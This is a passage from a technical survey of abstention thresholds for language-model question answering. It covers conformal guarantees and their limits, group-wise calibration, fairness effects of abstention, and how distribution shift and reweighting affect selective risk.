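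Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that a guarantee for each input makes prediction sets too large to be useful. He adapted a lemma from Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). Suppose a method's sets contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − *α* at almost every input, whatever the distribution. Then, at almost any input that has zero probability of occurring again, each possible answer must be in the set with probability at least 1 − *α*. For a question with four options and *α* = 10%, the set must contain at least 3.6 options on average. If the answer is a number, the set is infinitely long at least 90% of the time. A method could do as well without any data by returning every option 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

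Selective answering returns one answer or none, so these theorems do not apply to it directly, but the idea behind the proof carries over. If a question makes up one in a million of all questions, a validation set of 1,000 examples will omit it 99.9% of the time. Suppose two worlds differ only in the correct answer to this question, so that the system's reply is right in one and wrong in the other.

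When the validation set does not include the question, the validation data are the same in both worlds, so the operator chooses the same threshold and the system makes the same decision about the question. If the system releases the reply in the world where the reply is right, it also releases it in the world where the reply is wrong, and there the error rate on this question is 100%. A procedure that guaranteed at most 10% error on each question it answers, in every possible world, could therefore release this reply only when the validation set included the question, which happens at most 0.1% of the time. It would have to abstain on practically every rare question.

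Vovk's theorem requires inputs with zero probability, so it doesn't strictly apply to text, where any particular string has some small probability of occurring. The two-worlds argument still applies, because it requires only that the question be rare compared with the size of the validation set.

A related result applies more directly to whether an answer is right, because it concerns outcomes with only two values. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied intervals for the probability of a "yes" outcome given the input. The intervals had to contain the true probability only on average over inputs, a much weaker requirement than containing it at each one. Even so, they do not generally shrink to a point as the sample grows. If "yes" means that an answer is right, and every answer has exactly a 90% chance of being right, Barber's formula implies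 that a 95% interval has an average length of at least 0.75, however many examples the operator labels.

Each question provides only one outcome. If no input appears twice, the data cannot distinguish the case where every answer has a 90% chance of being right from the case where 90% of the answers are certain to be right and the rest are certain to be wrong. An interval for a single answer's chance of being right has to be wide to be valid in both cases.

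The theorems show that a *guarantee* for each input requires either an assumption about how inputs relate to one another or inputs that repeat. They don't show that single answers are unreliable, or that estimates of their reliability are useless. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, lists the main cases where such a guarantee is possible. The analyst may know the distribution or assume one, as in Bayesian statistics, or the input may recur with positive probability. For example, if thousands of people ask the help desk the same question, someone can check the answer.

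One can also assume that similar inputs have similar error rates. Under conditions of this sort, Lei and Wasserman obtained guarantees that approach validity at each input as the sample grows. The assumption is hard to defend for language in general, because adding the word "not" to a question barely changes its text but can reverse its answer.

### Calibration among the answered cases

In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) propose a goal between an average over everything and a guarantee for each input. Their main example is a model that reads a CT scan and estimates the patient's chance of developing lung cancer within six years. For a patient whose true risk is 30%, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, and an ordinary selective system could count it as a success. But the doctor needs to know about the 30% risk because it might change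 the patient's care.

Fisch and colleagues therefore ask for **selective calibration**. Let *f(X)* be the model's estimate of the probability that the outcome *Y* is 1, and let *g(X)* = 1 mean that the system accepts the case. The condition is

E[*Y* | *f(X)* = *v*, *g(X)* = 1] = *v* for every estimate *v* that the system gives.

Among accepted patients with an estimated risk of 70%, for instance, 70% should develop cancer. A selectively calibrated system rejects cases where the risk estimate is likely to be inaccurate. It can therefore accept a patient with an estimated risk of 50%, whom a confidence threshold would reject, as long as that estimate is trustworthy.

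To find such cases, they train a separate selector on artificially distorted versions of the training data to learn which inputs tend to have misleading estimates. In their experiments, this reduced calibration error, measured across all levels of coverage, by 18–25% compared with selection by confidence and similar rules. The training aims for low calibration error but does not guarantee it.

Selective calibration would help the system with scores of 0.99 and 0.80. Answers that score 0.80 are right only 70% of the time, so the operator would have to correct that score to 0.70 or stop reporting it. Selective calibration would change nothing at the help desk, because the score of 0.942 already satisfies the condition. Calibration uses only each answer's score, so it cannot reveal differences between answers with the same score.

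### Guarantees for groups named in advance

To protect users who ask about changed rules, the help desk has to use information that the score lacks. If it can recognise these questions when they arrive, it can validate them separately. With the same score for all questions, validation would fail for those about changed rules and pass for the others. The help desk would then keep 90% of its current answers, with an error rate of 2%.

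Vovk proves that this approach works for prediction sets. The method sorts examples into categories by a rule that does not depend on the calibration data, and compares each new example only with calibration examples in its own category. The error rate in every category then meets the target on average over calibration sets. His motivating example is a predictor whose overall error rate may be 5% even though it is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women.

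The operator has to name the groups in advance, because a guarantee for every group anyone might think of later is almost as demanding as a guarantee for every input. Suppose an operator wants at most 10% error in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the released answers. One such group contains all the mistakes, plus enough correct answers to reach a tenth if necessary. Keeping that group's error rate to 10% requires an overall selective risk of at most 1%.

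Barber and colleagues prove an equivalent result for prediction intervals. A method can be correct 95% of the time in every group containing at least a tenth of the population by aiming to be correct 99.5% of the time overall. When inputs never repeat exactly, no method can produce much shorter intervals on average than this crude approach does.

Large families of overlapping groups, such as "all patients similar to this one", fall between a short list of groups and every possible group. Barber and colleagues measure the complexity of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. When the VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples in the smallest group, their method gives intervals close to the best of their type. When it is more than about twice the sample size, the method can do no better than the crude approach,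 intuitively because a family that can pick out any subset of the data can pick out the mistakes.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) mentions another way to relax the requirement, in which a function assigns each input a weight and the weighted average error has to meet the target. Requiring the target to hold within a named group is the special case where the weight is one inside the group and zero outside it.

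Group guarantees require more data, as Priye and colleagues' sample sizes showed, and the original problem remains within each group. In the group of changed rules, for example, answers on some topics may be wrong 10% of the time and answers on others 70%.

### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether one strict threshold protects the groups on which a system is less accurate, by making it abstain more often for them. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each, a feature usually accompanies the right answer without determining it. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients matter most because they may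 still be untreated.

Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets. For the group that had been least accurate without abstention, the results were much worse:

- On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system abstained more.
- On the X-rays and two other datasets, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage dropped from 100% to 50%. But accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

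Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the *margin*, which equals the confidence score when the answer is right and the negative of that score when it is wrong. A threshold *τ* removes all answers with margins between −*τ* and *τ*, leaving confident right answers above *τ* and confident mistakes below −*τ*.

Suppose the margins in a large group follow a bell curve centred at 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Without abstention, 84% of the group's answers are right, and a threshold of 1 raises this to 96%. In a small group with the same curve centred at −0.5, the threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because it removes a larger proportion of the right answers than of the mistakes. If the large group supplies 90% of the questions, overall accuracy rises from 79% to 90%, so an operator who looks only at the average will see an improvement.

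Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the bell curve. As the threshold rises, accuracy steadily improves in groups that start at 50% or above and steadily declines in the others. They also compared each system with a reference that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread them across groups at random. The real systems did worse than this reference on the worst group, so abstention favored the stronger groups over the worst one.

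The best remedy in the study was to train the model with group DRO, a method that minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst and needs group labels during training. With these models, accuracy in the worst group rose consistently as the threshold went up, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The models in the study date from 2020 or earlier, so the sizes of the gaps may not apply to current language models. But the margin-based explanation applies to any system that is confidently wrong about a particular group.

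### Separate thresholds on a language-model benchmark

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested group thresholds on three language models with four to eight billion parameters. They arranged the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top and easy, medium and hard questions below. The system first tries the threshold for a question's narrowest group. If that group has no validated threshold, or the score does not reach it, the system falls back on the threshold for a broader group. A broader group handles only the questions left over from the narrower ones, so the method sets its threshold using those questions.

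Their main tests used 1,172 science questions from ARC-Challenge, randomly split 500 times into one half for choosing thresholds and one half for testing. The target risk was 10% and *δ* was 5%. They sorted questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's own uncertainty score. To imitate a change in the mix of questions, they chose thresholds on equal parts of each and tested on 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard questions. They repeated the test using a different model's score to define difficulty, because sorting by the model's own score could exaggerate the effect. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the error rate among answered test questions exceeded 10%.

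| Model | One threshold, same mix | One threshold, harder mix | Separate thresholds, harder mix | One threshold, harder mix by another model's score | Separate thresholds, harder mix by another model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

The paper's introduction describes the 47% as violations of a limit for each group, but the experiment measured the error rate over all answered questions. The result therefore shows that a limit on the average error rate stopped holding when the proportions of the groups changed. The separate thresholds in the table were set one for each difficulty level, without the tree.

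With an unchanged mix, the full method cut violations to zero for Qwen and Llama and to 3% for Gemma. It also answered far fewer questions, with coverage falling from 85% to 48% for Qwen, from 70% to 48% for Llama and from 29% to 8% for Gemma.

Most of the full method's benefit came from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues measured error separately at each difficulty level. With the usual single threshold, error at the worst level exceeded 10% in 70–96% of trials. They then tightened the single threshold to match the full method's coverage. With the mix of questions unchanged, the worst level exceeded 10% error in 1–2.4% of trials, almost exactly as often as under the full method. With the harder mix, the two rates were also equal for Qwen and Llama, but Gemma's was 8.6% with the single threshold and 5.4% with the full method.

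This is expected when the groups follow the confidence score, because the hard questions then have low scores and a stricter threshold removes them, as raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 did in the earlier example. A stricter threshold would not work at the help desk, where both kinds of question have the same score. In the experiment, the operator of a single threshold would have had to run the group method first to know how strict to be.

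The proof by Salem and colleagues does not establish that all groups meet the target with 95% probability, because they divide *δ* among the groups but not among the thresholds. For each group, they try 100 thresholds and keep the most lenient one that passes, without correcting for multiple testing. Adding more thresholds can only leave the chosen one unchanged or make it more lenient, but they argue that a finer grid can only make it stricter. Fixed-sequence testing would repair the guarantee.

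The gap may help explain why a single threshold exceeded the target in 9–11% of trials even when the mix stayed the same. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of calibration examples, but the binomial bound is valid for samples of any size. Their way of counting violations probably contributed too. They compared the observed error rate on about 500 answers or fewer with 10%, and a system with a true risk of 9% would exceed 10% on 500 answers about one time in five. Both halves also came from the same pool of questions, so a calibration half with unusually few mistakes left more of them for the test half. None of this explains Qwen's jump from 11% to 47%, because the same scan and the same way of counting produced both figures.

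### Whether an operator needs more than the average

An operator who serves many people may not need to know the probability that a particular answer is wrong. If a service releases 100,000 answers with a selective risk of 5.8%, about 5,800 will be wrong, whichever users receive them. A company that pays a fixed sum for each mistake can budget from the average risk alone.

The reply is right for an operator in that position, but it assumes that all mistakes cost the same. Suppose a mistake about a changed rule costs the company ten times as much as a mistake about an old one. Out of 1,000 released answers, the 18 mistakes about old rules cost 18 units and the 40 about changed rules cost 400. Answers about changed rules are a tenth of the output but account for 96% of the cost of mistakes. A company that knew this might decline those questions even though the overall error rate meets its target.

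The average error rate also matters less to users than to the operator. Someone who asks the help desk about all sorts of rules over many years will see an error rate near 5.8%, but someone who asks once, about a rule that changed last month, has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer. The operator can truthfully tell both of them that at most 10% of released answers are wrong, but not that each of them has just received an answer that is at least 90% likely to be right.

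Even an operator who cares only about the total number of mistakes needs the mix of questions to stay the same, because more questions about changed rules would raise the average error rate.

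## What must stay the same when a threshold moves to deployment

A validated threshold's guarantee covers only new questions from the same distribution, and the distribution rarely stays fixed in deployment. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which applies exact binomial bounds to image classifiers, says that these bounds give no guarantee under arbitrary distribution shift. Many changes are harmless, however, and writing selective risk as an average over scores helps to distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

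### The mix of scores and the error rate at each score

Let *w(s)* be the share of answered questions that have score *s*, and *e(s)* the error rate among answers with that score. Selective risk is then

*R* = Σ *w(s)* *e(s)*, summed over all scores *s* ≥ *τ*.

Write *w′*, *e′* and *R′* for the same quantities in deployment. The change in selective risk is

*R′* − *R* = Σ [*w′(s)* − *w(s)*] *e(s)* + Σ *w′(s)* [*e′(s)* − *e(s)*].

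The left sum is the effect of a new mix of scores at the old error rates, and the right sum is the effect of new error rates under the new mix. Either effect can make a frozen threshold fail, and the two can also cancel out.

In the previous section's two-score example, 80% of released answers scored 0.99 and 20% scored 0.80, with error rates of 1% and 30%. If the proportions reverse, selective risk rises from 6.8% to 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.2%. The whole rise comes from the change in proportions, because the error rate at each score stays the same.

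At the help desk, 2% of answers about stable rules and 40% of those about changed rules were wrong. If the share of answers about changed rules grows from a tenth to half, selective risk rises from 5.8% to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%. Every answer still scores 0.942, so the mix of scores doesn't change and the whole rise comes from the error rate at that score. An operator watching a histogram of scores would notice the reversed proportions in the example with two scores, but not the change at the help desk.

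*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a two-part formula of this kind for the inputs and looks for subgroups that either part affects badly. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, allow the split to use any variable, such as the input, a feature of it, or the right answer. The choice of variable affects the diagnosis. The help desk's problem is a changed error rate when the split is by score, but a changed mix when the split is by kind of rule, because the error rates of 2% and 40% stayed the same.

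In an experiment with the same structure, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs, leaving education out of the features. Its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Using their method, they attributed much of the drop to a change in the relationship between the recorded features and employment. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

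They also point out that error rates can be compared only where both datasets have examples. This matters because a threshold releases every answer that scores above it, including answers with scores that never occurred in validation. If no validation answer scored above 0.95 and the deployed system gives some answers 0.99, the validation data contain no error rate for those answers.

### When no change in the mix can break the target

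One condition makes the mix of scores irrelevant. Suppose the deployment error rate *e′(s)* is at most *α* at every score above the threshold. Then

*R′* = Σ *w′(s)* *e′(s)* ≤ Σ *w′(s)* *α* = *α*,

because the shares *w′(s)* add up to one. The proof uses nothing else about the shares, so it holds for any mix.

The condition is also necessary. If the error rate exceeds *α* at any score at or above the threshold, a deployment in which every answer has that score misses the target. In the example with two scores and a 10% target, a threshold of 0.99 meets the condition, but a threshold of 0.80 fails it because answers scoring 0.80 are wrong 30% of the time.

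For a calibrated score, *e(s)* = 1 − *s*, so the condition requires a threshold of at least 1 − *α*. This is the cut-off from Chow's rule with *t* = 1 − *α*. A lower threshold can meet the target on average, but only while the mix of scores stays favourable.

The error rates also have to stay below *α* after deployment. The help desk's error rate at its only score was 5.8%, below a 10% limit, but later rose to 21%.

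Ordinary validation tests only the average over all answered questions, so it does not check the condition. An operator could divide the scores into bands and validate each band separately. Based on Priye and colleagues' sample sizes, five bands would need about eight times as many answered examples as a single test. Even then, each test would limit only the average within its band.

If the error rate never rises with the score, the operator can save work by testing a band of answers just *below* the threshold. If their average error rate is at most *α*, at least one score in the band has an error rate that low, and so does every score above the threshold. But the error rate can rise with the score, as the confident mistake in the ten-answer table showed.

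### Covariate, label and conditional shift

The literature usually classifies shifts by what happens to the inputs and the right answers, without reference to scores.

In **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs (called "covariates" in statistics) changes, but the chance of each outcome given the full input stays the same. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) states the assumption this way. For example, employees may ask the help desk mostly about tax forms in January and mostly about holidays in June, while the right answer to each question is the same all year.

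In **label shift**, the frequencies of the classes change, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. The term applies when answers fall into fixed classes, as in CLINC150, a collection of user requests that a system has to sort by intent. Some requests fit none of the available intents. These out-of-scope requests make up 6.25% of the pool on which Priye and colleagues validate their thresholds, but 18.18% of the official test data. If out-of-scope requests look the same in both sets, this is a label shift.

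In **conditional shift**, the chance of a correct answer changes for the same input. When the sales tax rate changes, for example, so does the right answer to "What is the standard rate of sales tax?", and a system that still gives the old rate with the same confidence is wrong. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) notes that assuming covariate shift rules out this possibility.

Label shift can also change the chance of a correct answer for the same input. Suppose a bank's customers write "my card doesn't work" equally often whether their card is blocked or has expired, and the system always replies that it is blocked. If 90% of requests come from people with blocked cards and 10% from people with expired ones, the reply is right 90% of the time. If a large batch of cards expires and the two groups become equal, the reply is right only half the time, but its confidence score stays the same because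 the message hasn't changed. The chance of a correct answer for a given input changes this way only when the input leaves the class uncertain. If customers always wrote which problem they had, the new frequencies would change only the mix of inputs.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that choose from a supplied list of options. The changes it tests include reordering the options, rewording them, adding a near-duplicate of one, and removing the correct one. Removing the correct option makes every answer wrong, even though the question and the model stay the same.

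### Why covariate shift can change the error rate at a score

It is tempting to think that covariate shift can affect only the mix of scores, because it leaves the chance of a right answer to each question alone. But many different questions can share a score. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proves a formula for calibration that, applied to mistakes, reads

*e(s)* = E[ P(wrong | *X*) | *s(X)* = *s* ].

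The error rate at a score is the average chance of error over the inputs *X* that receive that score. Covariate shift doesn't change any input's chance of error, but it can change the average by changing how often each input occurs. At the help desk, the error rate at a score of 0.942 rose to 21% even though no question's right answer or chance of error changed.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that covariate shift in the full input need not carry over to a reduced description of that input. It does carry over if the description is "sufficient". A confidence score is sufficient if it retains everything in the input that bears on whether the answer is right.

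A score can withstand a particular shift without being that informative. If the help desk's score were 0.98 for stable rules and 0.60 for changed ones, more questions about changed rules would alter only the mix of scores, and a threshold of 0.90 would keep the error rate at 2%. In general, the score has to be calibrated within each group whose share may change. *Multicalibration* requires scores to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) uses it to obtain accurate predictions under covariate shift. For conditional shift, its groups have to depend on outcomes as well as inputs, and an operator doesn't know the outcome when a question arrives.

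A model's representations of its inputs can look the same before and after a shift while the error rates for a given representation get worse. Cai and colleagues found this in models that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 and later. One training method, DANN, pushes a network to represent old and new images in ways that are hard to tell apart. Compared with ordinary training, DANN reduced the loss due to a changed mix of representations but greatly increased the loss due to changed error rates for a given representation, and it did no better overall on the new images.

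### How far a given amount of shift can raise the risk

An operator may not know what kind of shift to expect but may be willing to assume that it is small. The **total variation distance**, *ε*, measures the size of the shift. It is the largest difference between any event's probability in validation and its probability in deployment, where an event is a set of questions paired with their right answers. If *ε* is 0.05, no event is more than five percentage points more likely in deployment than in validation.

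Suppose a frozen threshold has coverage *c* and selective risk *r* on the validation distribution. Wrong released answers then make up *rc* of all questions, and right ones make up (1 − *r*)*c*. In deployment, the share of wrong ones is at most *rc* + *ε* and the share of right ones is at least (1 − *r*)*c* − *ε*. Selective risk is the wrong share divided by the sum of the two, so it is highest when the wrong share is as large as possible and the right share as small as possible:

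(*rc* + *ε*) / [*rc* + *ε* + (1 − *r*)*c* − *ε*] = (*rc* + *ε*)/*c* = *r* + *ε*/*c*.

The formula holds for *ε* up to (1 − *r*)*c*. At that point, every released answer could be wrong.

With *r* = 0.05, *c* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.05, the bound is 0.15. Out of 1,000 questions, the system answers 500 and gets 25 of them wrong. If 50 of its right answers become wrong and nothing else changes, it gets 75 of the 500 wrong, or 15%. This equals the bound, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

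The table shows how coverage affects a system with a selective risk of 5% in validation.

| Coverage | Highest selective risk after a shift of 0.05 | Largest shift that always keeps risk at or below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.050 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.025 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.010 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.005 |

A system that answers only a tenth of its questions can miss a 10% target if slightly more than one question in 200 changes. A stricter threshold can therefore raise the worst-case risk. If raising the threshold cuts selective risk from 5% to 2% but also reduces coverage from 50% to 20%, the bound for a shift of 0.05 rises from 15% to 27%.

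In the worst case, every change affects a right answer that the system releases. If the right answer changed for a random 5% of questions instead, making the system's replies to them wrong, selective risk would rise from 5% to 9.75% at any coverage. But some real changes mostly affect confident answers. A model is likely to be confident about who holds a well-known office, and it stays confident after someone else takes over. Priye and colleagues simulate this kind of conditional shift by turning a fraction of confident right answers into errors.

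The division by *c* comes from counting errors only among answered questions. The share of all questions that are answered wrongly can rise by at most *ε*, from 2.5% to 7.5% in the example. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound, also without the division, for software that flags documents as possibly machine-written. If the chance of flagging a human-written document is at most *α* before a shift, it is at most *α* + *ε* afterwards.

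Rabanser and Papernot also treat shift as a separate term in the performance of a selective classifier. They choose a family of functions, compare each function's average under the old and new distributions, and bound the term by the largest difference. Their formula does not divide by coverage *c*, so it can hold only if the family includes functions with values as large as 1/*c*. In the example, the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.05, but selective risk rises by 0.10.

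For many shifts, the bound is far above the actual risk. Suppose the help desk answers every question, and the share of questions about changed rules rises from 10% to 50%. This is a shift of 0.4, for which the bound would allow a selective risk of 45.8%, but the actual risk is 21%.

The bound is also hard to use as a guarantee, because the operator has to justify a value for *ε*. They cannot estimate it from unlabelled questions alone, since the distance also covers changes in the right answers. Mandap and colleagues add that a small deployment sample is not enough either, unless the operator restricts the distributions it might have come from. An operator with enough labelled deployment data could measure the new selective risk directly and would not need the bound. The bound is mainly useful for showing how much change a system could tolerate.

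### The model, the prompt and the grading rule

The system that answers the questions can change even when the questions stay the same. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that such guarantees depend on the specific predictor configuration that the operator calibrated.

A new version of a model can be more accurate and still make the threshold invalid. Suppose the old version would get 25% of questions wrong if it answered them all, but gets only 5% wrong among those that score above the threshold. The new version would get only 15% of all questions wrong, but it scores every answer above the threshold, so the system answers everything and selective risk rises from 5% to 15%. If another company hosts the model, the operator may not know that the version has changed.

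The prompt also matters because it affects both the answers and their scores. Salem and colleagues tested a threshold set with one prompt wording on other versions of the prompt. Selective risk was 7.8% when they reworded the prompt in a formal style, but it rose to 20.3%, twice the target, when they asked the same model to reason step by step.

If a system retrieves documents and gives them to the model with the question, a new document in the collection can change the answer to an old question, and its score, without any change to the model or the prompt. Decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token, also affect answers and scores. A system that scores an answer by how many of ten samples agree with it can give a score of 0.7. If the operator draws only five samples to save money, the possible scores are multiples of 0.2, and a threshold of 0.7 works like a threshold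 of 0.8. More randomness in the sampling would tend to reduce agreement and therefore lower the scores.

The grading rule determines what counts as wrong. If the grader in validation accepts one wrong answer in three, a measured error rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 15%. Random grading mistakes usually raise the measured error rate instead, because most released answers are right and most of the mistakes therefore mark right answers as wrong. With a true error rate of 5%, reversing a random 10% of the grades produces a measured error rate of 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%. When Salem and colleagues reversed 10% of the grades in their calibration data, one model's coverage fell from 85% to 8.5%, with almost no errors among its remaining answers.

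Finally, the questions must not depend on the system's earlier answers in ways they did not during validation. A user who gets "I don't know" may rephrase the question until the system answers. If each wording independently has a 10% chance of producing a wrong answer above the threshold, five attempts have a 41% chance of producing at least one such answer. Mandap and colleagues warn of a similar problem in screening for machine-written text, where choosing a document after querying the detector can invalidate the guarantee. Earlier answers can also change the questions more slowly. If the company publishes the help desk's reliable answers on a web page, employees stop asking those questions and the harder ones remain.

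Dependence among deployment questions matters less if they still come from the validation distribution. If a batch contains a hundred questions about one document, its error rate is less predictable, but the long-run average error rate does not change.

### Which assumptions data can test

In the table, unlabelled data means deployment questions with the system's answers and scores. Labelled data also includes a judgement of whether each answer is right.

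| What must stay the same | Can unlabelled data test it? | Can labelled data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of scores above the threshold | Yes | Yes, but labels add nothing |
| Error rate at each score | No | Yes, as an average over a band of scores |
| Mix of inputs | Partly, for the features the operator compares | Labels add nothing |
| Frequencies of the classes | Yes, from the predicted classes, if inputs within each class look as before | Yes |
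| Chance of a right answer to the same question | No | On average, or for a question that recurs |
| Model, prompt, retrieval and decoding | Yes, by rerunning old questions and comparing answers and scores | Labels add nothing |
| Grading rule | No | Yes, by grading the same answers under both rules |
| Independence from the system's earlier answers | Partly, from logs of rephrased questions | Yes, for the effect on the error rate |
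| Resemblance of future questions to past ones | No | No |

Unlabelled data cannot reveal a pure conditional shift. Two deployments could have the same questions, answers and scores, and differ only in which answers are right. Their unlabelled data would be identical, so any test on them would give the same result. *Beyond Reweighting* argues that the size of an observed covariate shift can help predict the size of an unobserved conditional one. This requires assuming that the two kinds of shift are related in the new data as they were in the old.

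An operator can check whether the mix of inputs has changed by training a classifier to tell validation questions from deployment questions, as Cai and colleagues do with their two datasets. If the classifier beats chance on questions held out from its training, the mix has changed. The threshold may still hold, since the new questions may be easier.

To detect changes in class frequencies, Saeed and colleagues count how often the model predicts each class in a window of 50 decisions and compare the counts with reference frequencies using a chi-squared test. They set the alarm so that at most 5% of streams without a shift trigger it. The test caught 95–99% of class-frequency shifts that detectors based on confidence or on the model's internal representation of the text missed. The confidence histogram can miss such a shift because a model may be equally confident about common and rare classes.

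Labelled data can reveal a higher error rate from any cause, but small increases are hard to detect, and users have already received wrong answers by the time a monitor reacts. Suppose an operator checks 100 released answers at random and raises an alarm at ten or more errors. If the selective risk is still 5%, the alarm goes off falsely about 3% of the time. If the risk has risen to 15%, the alarm goes off 94% of the time, but at 7.5% it goes off only 22% of the time. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labels 5% of traffic and allows for repeated checks. With a conditional shift of 2.5%, it had raised the alarm only 11.3% of the time after 2,000 probes.

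Nobody can test in advance whether next month's questions will resemble this month's. Saeed and colleagues guarantee the error rate only for kinds of data they have already sampled and labelled. For unseen shifts, they say no such guarantee is possible and report how often their thresholds missed the target in experiments.

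## Methods for correcting a threshold after the data change

When deployment questions differ from validation questions, an operator can correct the old validation data, collect new labels, add a safety margin, or keep adjusting the threshold as the system runs. Each method drops the assumption that the data have not changed, but most replace it with another.

| Method | Data needed from deployment | Assumption | Cost in coverage |
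|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by inputs | Unlabelled questions | The same question is as likely to get a wrong answer as before | Stricter threshold, because the old labels carry less information |
| Reweighting by classes | New class frequencies | Inputs within each class look as before | Stricter threshold, for the same reason |
| Validating on fresh labels | Labelled questions | Future questions resemble the newly labelled ones | Depends on the new error rate and the number of labels |
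| Worst-case allowance | None | The shift is no larger than a stated size | Fewer answers, even if no shift occurs |
| Online adjustment | Labels soon after each decision | None for the long-run average | Varies as the threshold moves |

### Reweighting by inputs

Covariate shift changes how often each question occurs but not the chance that the system answers it wrongly. The old labels are still informative, and only their proportions are off. Reweighting corrects the proportions by giving each validation example *x* the weight

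*w(x)* = *q(x)*/*p(x)*,

where *p(x)* is the question's frequency in validation and *q(x)* its frequency in deployment. A question that has become three times as common counts three times. The new estimate of selective risk is the total weight of the wrong answers at or above the threshold, divided by the total weight of all answers at or above it.

In the earlier help-desk example, every answer had the same score. Suppose a better score partly separates questions about stable rules from questions about changed ones. The operator has 1,000 labelled questions, 900 about stable rules and 100 about changed ones, and learns that the two kinds have become equally common.

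| Rule | Weight | Answered at 0.80 | Wrong at 0.80 | Answered at 0.90 | Wrong at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 900 | 18 | 810 | 9 |
| Changed | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 1,000 | 210 | 650 | 25 |

Applying the weights raises the calculated selective risk at a threshold of 0.80 from 5.8% to 21%, which is above a 10% target. Raising the threshold to 0.90 lowers the weighted risk to 25/650 = 3.8%, which meets the target but cuts coverage from 100% to 65%.

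Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few examples now count for a lot. At 0.90, four mistakes about changed rules supply 80% of the weighted errors. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the *effective sample size*,

*n̂* = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*².

For the 850 answers at or above 0.90, this is 650²/1,250 = 338, so the weighted answers give about as precise an estimate as 338 unweighted ones.

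The binomial test needs whole-number error counts, so it cannot use weights directly. The operator can instead use rejection sampling, randomly discarding examples so that the proportions match deployment. In this example, the operator keeps all 100 questions about changed rules and a random ninth of the others, about 200 in total. If the weights are correct, the remaining examples are independent draws from the deployment distribution, and the ordinary test applies. At a threshold of 0.90, a typical subsample contains 130 answers with five mistakes. If the true risk were 10%, five or fewer mistakes would occur only 0.8% of the time, so the threshold passes.

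Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced this kind of weighting for prediction sets in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. They proved that, with the correct weights, the sets contain the right answer at the target rate, on average over validation sets. Their method also gives the new input a weight, and if that weight is more than a share *α* of the total, the set includes every possible answer. For example, with 100 validation examples of weight 1 and *α* = 10%, an input of weight 12 gets such a set because its share is 12/112, or about 10.7%. In selective answering, the equivalent would be to abstain on inputs that the validation data hardly covered.

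One test of the method used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Each of 5,000 trials resampled the test data to create a shift of known form. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratios raised the rate under the shift to 90.8%, but the rate varied more from trial to trial than it had without the shift. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) attributes this extra variation to the smaller effective sample.

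The correct weights are rarely known in practice. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024), a theoretical study of these weighted methods, assumes they are known. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest estimating them using a large set of unlabelled deployment inputs. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish validation questions from deployment questions, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a question a 75% chance of coming from deployment, the question's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An error that multiplies every weight by the same constant doesn't matter, because it cancels when the weights are divided by their total.

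Other errors do affect the risk estimate. If the operator's weights implied that 30% of questions concern changed rules instead of 50%, the estimated risk at a threshold of 0.80 would be 13.4% instead of 21%. A question type that never occurred in validation has no examples to reweight, however common it becomes.

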